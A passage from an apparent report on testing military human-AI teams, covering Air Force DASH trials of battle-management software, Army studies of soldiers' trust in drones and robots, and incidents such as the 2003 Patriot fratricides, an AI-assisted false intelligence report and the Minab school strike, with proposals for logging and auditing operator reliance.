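Preserving every manual skill would be a poor use of training time, because a crew that practises labelling vehicles by hand has less time for tactics or first aid. Some work also can't be done manually, since one analyst can't watch forty video feeds and a missile-defence crew may have only seconds to act. For these tasks, a second system or a plan to stop the mission is a better backup than manual skills. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes how developers have struggled for decades to find cost-effective ways to maintain skills, especially for military tasks that a soldier may never perform for real.

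To narrow the list, testers should first check whether well-practised operators can do the task by hand quickly enough to matter. If they can, the program can randomly assign operators to practise monthly, every three months or not at all, and compare their unaided scores after six months. A skill that holds up without practice needs only an occasional check. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that this may be true of well-learned physical skills, while navigation and fault diagnosis need more frequent practice. They add that computer-based simulators may be good enough for practising those mental skills, which would make practice cheaper.

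For skills that do fade, the program can estimate how many errors each hour of practice prevents. Suppose a unit has four one-hour outages a year, with 120 vehicles in each. If 12 hours of practice a year at labelling by hand keeps an operator's accuracy at 80% instead of 70%, it prevents 48 wrong reports, or four for each hour of practice. Suppose the unit also has 12 silent faults a year like the one described earlier, and six hours of practice at spotting them cuts the time to notice each from 40 minutes to 15. Each minute saved prevents 0.4 wrong reports, so this practice prevents 120 a year, or 20 for each hour. With these figures, the unit should practise spotting faults first.

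The calculation needs adjusting if some errors are much more serious than others. The number of failures in wartime is also uncertain because an enemy may cause them deliberately, so a program could repeat the calculation with several failure rates. If labelling by hand is worth practising only when outages happen every week, the unit could skip the monthly sessions and schedule a refresher before deploying against an enemy known for jamming.

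## Field trials with military operators

The best-documented recent trials of AI aids with serving operators are a US Air Force series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They give good evidence that software can produce battle plans much faster than people can. Most of the published figures describe the software's output rather than the crew's final decision, so the trials don't show how often crews catch a bad plan.

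The operators are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in battle. In each two-week sprint, companies and a team of Air Force programmers build software for one part of that job, and crews try it in simulated battles at an unclassified site in Las Vegas.

### Three sprints in 2025

In April 2025, DASH 1 tested software that suggests what a crew could do about a given unit, such as strike or resupply it. US and Canadian personnel first fought a scenario without the software and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. With the software, they made decisions seven times as fast and dealt with twice as many "dilemmas". The Air Force also counted three times as many valid solutions, though it isn't clear whether these were the crews' final choices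 or the software's suggestions.

The aided run always came second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Practice is unlikely to have made crews seven times faster, but it could account for much of a smaller improvement. Crews couldn't have used the tools first, because developers wrote many of them during the sprint. A second unaided run at the end would have shown how much crews had improved through practice.

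In DASH 2, in July, the software chose the best available weapon for an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone, and was as accurate as they were. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

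Officials have given very different figures for the same sprint. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the software took eight seconds against 16 minutes, and produced ten options against three. That makes it 120 times as fast, with about three times as many options. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, said it was 16 times as fast, with 30 times as many options. They may have been describing different tools or problems, but the Air Force hasn't published definitions that would confirm this.

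Claude also said some of the options were not viable. For example, the software might recommend an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover. That error looks more like a missing rule than an invented fact, although The War Zone calls such errors hallucinations in its headline. One of the battle managers told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

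The task in DASH 3, held in September, was to produce courses of action, which are sequences of steps for problems such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base. Seven teams built tools for operators from the US, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable" and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The organisers observed no hallucinations this time. Staff added the effects of weather by hand, so the sprint didn't fully test the kind of error that Claude had described.

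| Sprint | Crews without the tools | Result with the tools | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DASH 1** | Baseline scenario | Decisions 7 times as fast, twice as many dilemmas | Crews using software |
| **DASH 2** | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options | Software output |
| **DASH 3** | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool | Software output |

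### How far to trust 97% against 48%

Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages in all, but the people often forgot or misremembered them. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand.

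Some of these conditions are realistic, since crews in a war will also have to solve unfamiliar problems quickly. But a crew using its own equipment to plan a routine airstrike might do much better than 48%.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general. If seven tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest-scoring tool would get about 93% on average, by luck alone. That effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but it is a reason to retest the winning tool on new problems before quoting its score. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in making an executable plan.

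### Measuring the crew's decisions

The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared crews using the software with crews working without it, and the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance, workload and teaming. The Air Force has released very little of that data. Measurements of the software's speed and validity can't replace it, because two crews with identical software may make very different decisions.

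More options don't necessarily help a crew. In DASH 2, two tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of each 300 would be invalid. Checking all 300 at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, so crews would look only at the few that the software ranked highest. Testers need to know how often those few are valid, and how often the software ranks the best plan below them.

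A list of options has one advantage over a single recommendation, in that rejecting a good plan does less harm. If three of 100 plans from the best DASH 3 tool are invalid, a crew might replace each plan it rejects with one of its own. If 48% of the crew's plans are valid, catching all three errors gains about 1.4 valid plans, while wrongly rejecting three good plans loses about 1.6. If the crew can take the software's next plan instead, wrongly rejecting a good one loses little except time. This advantage disappears when the options share a flaw, as when a tool that ignores cloud ranks three infrared weapons in a row.

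To measure the team, the Air Force would need to log which options each crew saw and opened, what it decided and how long it took. Experts would then judge each plan without knowing whether a person or a machine had written it. DASH 2 already compared crews alone with crews using the software, so a future sprint would only need to add runs in which the tool's first choice goes forward unchanged. Testers could also put an attractive but invalid plan at the top of some lists and count how many crews approved it. The Air Force already needed a way to judge plans to arrive at 97% and 48%, so the main extra work would be judging the crews' final decisions.

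One DASH 3 participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said she began as a sceptic but came to trust tools whose outputs were "about 80% solutions". An operator can reasonably value a good first draft. But the published results don't report whether she and her colleagues found the flaws in the other 20%, so they don't show whether more trust was justified.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger version called MASH, which joined three tools from different companies into one sequence. The first identified what was present, the second matched it with available weapons or other capabilities, and the third generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but with the software could do five or six in that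 time. That comparison again reflects a week of practice as well as the software. Ohlund said early trends matched the previous results but the analysis was continuing.

Chaining tools together makes their output harder for an operator to check. If three stages are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, about 73% of the final plans will contain no error from any stage. An operator who sees a sensible plan for striking a missile launcher may not think to check whether the first tool correctly identified the target as a launcher.

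A Space Force officer led the crew in the next sprint, in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, and showed the results to developers and operators at once. The laboratory's Elizabeth Frost said the sprint demonstrated that a well-designed team can free an operator's "cognitive resources", but the Air Force's account gives no workload scores or error rates. The software could make a proper team test much cheaper if it records what crews decide as well as how fast they work.

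### The calibrated trust center and soldier exercises

The Army has studied a smaller number of soldiers in more detail as part of work by the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). The Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the center in 2023. Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* explains that there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust, and that CaTE was to develop them.

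In April 2025 CaTE published a guidebook by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. An outside summary, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), says the guidebook emphasizes the system's trustworthiness and its operators' trust. That August, *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) advised developers on preparing data, a stage well before a crew uses the aid.

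The center's work most relevant to testing operators came from an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Tabletop wargame** | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with the robots expected by 2030 and 2040 |
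| **Drone demonstration** | 10 | Handled four kinds of drone and watched live fire |
| **Force-on-force exercise** | 18 | Trained on new systems and fought with simulated munitions for three weeks |
| **Engineering event** | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| **Virtual environment** | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| **Live fire** | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or fired a robot's weapon |

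Researchers stayed with soldiers for a month around the force-on-force exercise, starting before the soldiers' first training on the equipment. They clipped recorders and body cameras to commanders and operators and filmed them planning, fighting and reviewing their missions. Eleven soldiers from one platoon also rated their trust in an armed drone before and after training, after platoon missions, and after company missions. Repeated ratings can show when trust changes, which a single survey at the end of an exercise can't.

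The laboratory then rebuilt the experience in a virtual environment with the same terrain, controllers and systems, and included mistakes that soldiers and machines had made in the earlier events. Such a simulator can present many soldiers with the same problem found in the field while changing one thing, such as how much the drone does by itself. The virtual test recorded performance and reliance as well as trust, but Mezzacappa and colleagues give no results and describe the analysis as unfinished.

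The researchers report a disappointing result for their new survey on trust in combat. The laboratory wrote it because existing trust questionnaires drew mainly on civilians or young service members with little operational experience. The survey asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. The researchers then applied factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, to data from 67 soldiers across three events.

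Three of the four groups of questions concerned whether the machine works and follows the plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that ran opposite to the expected direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the survey may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. Sixty-seven people is also a small sample for identifying four groups. Until a revised version measures trust more clearly, testers would be safer using an established questionnaire such as TOAST, plus a few separate questions about combat.

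### Operational test reports

Operational tests should be a better source of evidence than experiments on how operators use AI aids, because the law requires typical users and realistic conditions, but public findings are scarce. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) argues that the growing use of AI makes it more important than ever to assess usability and operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. It adds that surveys are "often the only means" of doing so.

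That is reasonable for frustration, which is hard to measure without asking operators. But DOT&E's list omits reliance, which testers can measure from computer logs.

The Army's IVAS headset, which puts a digital display in front of a soldier's eyes, is a case where planned operational evidence was never collected. Its success depended on soldiers being willing to wear it, though it isn't mainly a decision aid. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* cites the GAO's finding that version 1.2 didn't adequately fix problems users had reported with earlier versions, including poor performance in low light and the extra weight on their helmets. The Army had scheduled an operational assessment of that version for April 2025, but cancelled it and moved to a successor program, according to DOT&E's *Integrated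 Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. The cancellation saved money, but it left the successor's designers, who were to draw on version 1.2, without an operational assessment of it.

### Allied crews

Much of the public evidence on allied operators comes from American events. Canadians took part in DASH 1, and both Canadian and British operators took part in DASH 3, where they rotated through the same positions as the Americans. The published figures don't separate results by country, so they can't show whether, for example, British procedures led crews to check the software's plans more often. Comparable results from Britain's, Australia's or NATO's own exercises are hard to find.

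A larger Air Force experiment in 2025, called Capstone, included personnel from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025) describes crews repeating one scenario while the organisers increased the number and capability of the threats. Repetition makes runs easier to compare, but crews might cope with a harder version only because they remember the easier one.

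### What real crews reveal, and what a trial can hide

Field trials with real crews reveal problems that laboratory tasks leave out. In DASH 2, battle managers found that the software recommended Army, Navy, space and cyber systems that they didn't know well. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. This is a problem when the operator is meant to be a safeguard, because an aid is most useful when it proposes options the operator wouldn't have considered, and the operator is least able to check those options.

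Equipment failures can also ruin a trial's design. In the Army's live-fire event, the researchers assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones would perform with different levels of success, which could have shown how failures affect trust. The event ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of six soldiers finished a round of practice with it. The researchers lost much of the control that the three groups were meant to provide, although soldiers may learn something valuable about a weapon from seeing it break.

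Close contact between developers and operators also has both benefits and risks. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank study of military AI testing, recommends embedding operators with developers early, when changes are cheap. The DASH teams did this, and battle managers credited it with making the tools fit their work. But in DASH 2, developers often sat beside the operators during practice runs. An operator who can ask the programmer why a plan looks odd has help that a crew in service won't have. The final evaluation should therefore use fresh crews, with the developers out of the room.

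Trials of new tools can also hide disuse, because the crews are there to use them. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. A count of the assistant's good recommendations would not have shown that he had rejected it.

Bad results are less likely to become public than good ones, because the organisation that runs a trial usually decides what to release. The official account of DASH 2 gave the 70% figure for one tool alongside how easily its developers could have fixed it. Claude gave the example of the infrared weapon while answering a reporter's question at a conference. The Army's researchers, by contrast, published the failure of their own survey. The Air Force could make its next sprint more convincing by announcing beforehand which measures it will report, including the share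 of invalid plans that crews approve, and then reporting them for every tool, not only the best.

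## Accidents and wartime incidents

A military has less control over what becomes public after an accident than after a test, because people have died and outsiders demand an explanation. Official investigators have explained some incidents involving automated military systems almost minute by minute, while others are known only from unnamed sources. The incidents therefore differ greatly in how far they can be trusted as evidence about operator reliance.

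### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. It can recommend targets for the crew to approve or, in automatic mode, fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

In March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet hadn't answered the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its own equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, with a limited picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment hadn't arrived. The Army had trained them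 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, another unit's display showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired, and its missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

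The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in Iraq, where most of the aircraft overhead were friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. This created millions of opportunities for a mistake, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support it.

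John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, doubted that more control would be enough without better-prepared crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that developers had automated the Patriot system without thinking through what operators would still have to do, and that the Army had trained crews in routine drills rather than in judging the system's output.

Investigators established what the software got wrong, how long the crew that fired on the Tornado had to decide, and what their training covered. Nobody had measured the crew's trust in the system or their reliance on it, so the conclusion that they trusted it too much is an inference, though a reasonable one. Even a sceptical crew might have fired, since they had little other information to check the classification against.

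According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army neither fixed the problem adequately nor taught crews about it. Testing the crew and system together could have shown how crews would respond to a misclassification. In a simulator, testers could have mixed simulated missiles with friendly aircraft on flight paths that the software mistakes for those of missiles, cut the battery's data links and given the crew a minute to decide whether to fire. A separate trial could have checked whether crews knew what would happen if they brought launchers to ready in automatic mode.

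Tests of human-machine teams should also measure how long a team takes to stop after a mistake. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg identified a US Navy F/A-18 as an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Navy investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

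### The USS John S. McCain collision

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The accident is useful evidence about how teams transfer control, although the ship's touchscreen steering system didn't detect or recommend anything and so wasn't an AI aid. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed investigation in 2019.

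The captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. During the transfer, the crew unintentionally moved the steering to the second sailor's console as well. The helmsman reported a loss of steering, although the steering still worked. When the crew tried to slow down, they at first reduced power on only one of the two propeller shafts, which turned the ship further towards the tanker. The two ships collided about three minutes after the transfer.

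The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design made operator errors more likely. Some of the crew on watch had come from a cruiser with different controls, and the bridge team had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day. The system was in "backup manual" mode, which let a person at one console take over the steering without the agreement of the person at the other.

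The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use its computer-assisted modes except in emergencies. In this case, a mode that gave the crew more direct control removed a safeguard. The Navy said in 2019 that it would put physical throttles back on these destroyers, after crews asked for them in surveys.

A usability test with a rested crew who knew the console might well have missed the problem. Testers could have found it by asking tired sailors, some borrowed from another ship, to split the controls in heavy traffic. The measures for a degraded-mode test would have worked here too, even though nothing had broken. The crew detected a problem quickly but misdiagnosed it and recovered too late.

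### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the clearest reported case of over-reliance on a chatbot, no official investigation is public. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to that intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

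*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises a CNN report based on four unnamed sources. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

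The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had no immediate comment. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying.

If the account is right, the analyst made a commission error by passing on a wrong answer without checking it properly. The reason everyone else accepted the report is less certain. One interpretation is that the standard format made it look like ordinary intelligence work, but readers might have believed a badly formatted report too. The people who finally checked the report caught the error, so the case is evidence of late correction as well as over-reliance.

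A test of this team would have to include the officers who use the analysts' reports. Testers could give analysts a set of documents from which the chatbot draws a wrong conclusion, then pass the resulting reports to officers who have to decide whether to act. Half the officers would see a note showing which parts AI had written and which sources it had used. If those officers caught more errors than the others without rejecting correct reports more often, the note would be worth adding. The operational test manual excludes generative AI, so its specific requirements wouldn't oblige anyone to run such a test.

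### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a US Tomahawk missile struck the school, which was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built to separate them, sometime between 2013 and 2016.

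An unnamed official told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Central Command had held an initial report since April. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the nearly finished report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

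The role of AI is therefore disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the military used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and supports targeting decisions, to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Maven incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports do not establish that Maven suggested the school as a target.

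Officials in the preliminary inquiry into the strike on a school in Iran considered whether AI was to blame and thought it unlikely, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and others who blamed the people compiling target lists and thought the base had probably been on such a list long before the war. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old data.

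| Reported failure | Reported by | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school** | Albergotti | People made the error before any AI aid was involved |
| **A 2019 note about changes at the site was in a tool with no link to the target database** | The Decoder, from the Los Angeles Times | Reviewers couldn't consider a warning they never saw |
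| **Commanders bypassed warnings that target data was badly out of date** | Cohen, from unnamed sources | Commanders knowingly took a risk, which isn't automation bias |

All three could be true. A general warning that data is old can reach a commander even if a specific note about a building doesn't. Maven might also have moved an existing target up the list, or allowed planners to prepare more strikes than people could review properly. Only the unpublished records could confirm either possibility.

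What human reviewers did is just as uncertain. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally look over such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could request a computer comparison of old and new images. It isn't known whether anyone did. According to The Decoder, it is also unknown whether anyone ran an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. If reviewers saw only the old data, they might have approved the target without relying on AI.

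Policy may also have weakened the review. In 2025, the administration ended a Pentagon program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). A program manager who treated Minab as proof of automation bias might pay for operator training when the more urgent need was to connect two databases or restore a civilian-harm check.

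### Strikes before and after Maven

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. He concluded that civilian harm increased afterward and that there was no evidence that the software had reduced it. He published the analysis with Airwars and in The Intercept, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

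A before-and-after comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase, because other things were also changing. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and US Africa Command reported 35 strikes that year, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Shabibi couldn't compare strikes with and without Maven because the number of strikes in which the military used it is classified.

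Total harm can rise even if each strike becomes safer. Suppose 10% of 40 strikes harm civilians in one year, and 7% of 70 strikes do so in a later year. The number of harmful strikes rises from four to about five. Looking only at the percentage of strikes that harm civilians could hide some of Maven's effect, because faster detection may be one reason the military carries out more strikes. Testers would need to know how often Maven led to a strike that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

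Shabibi describes a strike of that kind in Syria, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who told NPR they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

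If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat. A model test that scored only detection would have counted this as a success. A team test would also need to score what the commander inferred from the detection.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These scores are old, and they measure the software and the analysts separately, so they don't show how accurate analysts are when they use Maven.

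### What incidents can't show

An incident almost never reveals how many similar errors operators caught. If an aid produces *N* labels with accuracy *p*, and operators reject a share *y* of the wrong ones, the number of errors that get through is

*N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *y*).

Suppose an aid produces 10,000 labels and its operators miss one error, which leads to a death. If the aid is 98% accurate, it made 200 errors and the operators caught 199, or 99.5%. If it is 99.98% accurate, it made two errors and the operators caught one, or 50%. The accident looks the same in both cases, even though the operators in the first are excellent and those in the second may hardly check the labels.

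An incident also cannot show what would have happened without the aid. US Patriot units successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003, by Hawley's count. Crews working by hand might have avoided shooting down the two aircraft but let some of those missiles through. Without a chatbot, the analyst in the Chinese ship case might have identified the cargo correctly, made a different mistake or never examined the manifest.

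Unnamed sources add another selection effect, because they choose what to tell reporters and may want to protect their organisation or the technology they work with. Secrecy can also stop a military from learning from its own cases. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the Minab investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders were still launching strikes.

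Testers can turn each incident into a scenario, and they shouldn't wait until the cause is certain. A test with outdated target data would be worthwhile whether or not Maven had any part in the Minab strike.

### Logging reliance after fielding

To get rates, a military has to record ordinary use as well as accidents. The log for the drone classifier could include the following.

| Record | Use |
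|---|---|
| **When the classifier was on, and who switched it off** | Reveals disuse |
| **Each label, the software version and the age of the data behind it** | Separates a classifier error from old data |
| **What the operator opened and for how long** | Gives a rough indication of checking |
| **The final label, with a short reason for any override** | Counts acceptances and overrides |
| **What the vehicle turned out to be, and how anyone knows** | Shows which decisions were right |

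The last item is by far the hardest to collect. A unit may investigate the vehicles it strikes but never return to the ones it decides to leave alone. Even for strikes, the evidence can be missing. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment at Minab. In that stage, analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

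A random audit can fill much of this gap. Suppose operators accept 9,000 labels and reject 1,000. Experts then examine 300 from each group, without seeing the classifier's label or the operator's decision. They find that 6 of the accepted labels (2%) and 90 of the rejected ones (30%) were wrong. Across all 10,000 labels, that implies about 180 wrong labels accepted and 300 rejected, so operators caught

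300 ÷ (300 + 180) = 62.5% of the errors.

They also accepted about 93% of the right labels. The catch rate depends heavily on those six errors, and chance variation in that number alone means the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 82%. Auditing more of the accepted labels would narrow the range.

The audit doesn't show how the operators would have done without the classifier. To find out, a unit could run matched trials on recorded footage. It could also hide the labels for randomly chosen periods during routine surveillance that won't lead directly to a strike, while the software keeps recording them. Withholding a useful aid in combat would be much harder to justify.

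A chatbot needs a different log, because an analyst may use only one sentence of its answer or rewrite all of it. The system could save the question, the sources, the answer and the model version, and attach them to any report the analyst produces. Auditors could then take a sample of reports, including ones that caused no trouble, and trace each important claim back to its source.

Logging can change how operators behave. They may stop overriding the classifier if their commander treats every override as disobedience, or add pointless overrides if the commander wants proof that they are checking. The people who analyse the log should therefore be outside the operators' chain of command. A time-stamped click also doesn't prove that anyone looked properly, as the life-support experiments showed. During combat, the system should record what it can automatically, and operators should explain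 their reasons at the debriefing, so that logging doesn't take time they need to check the labels.
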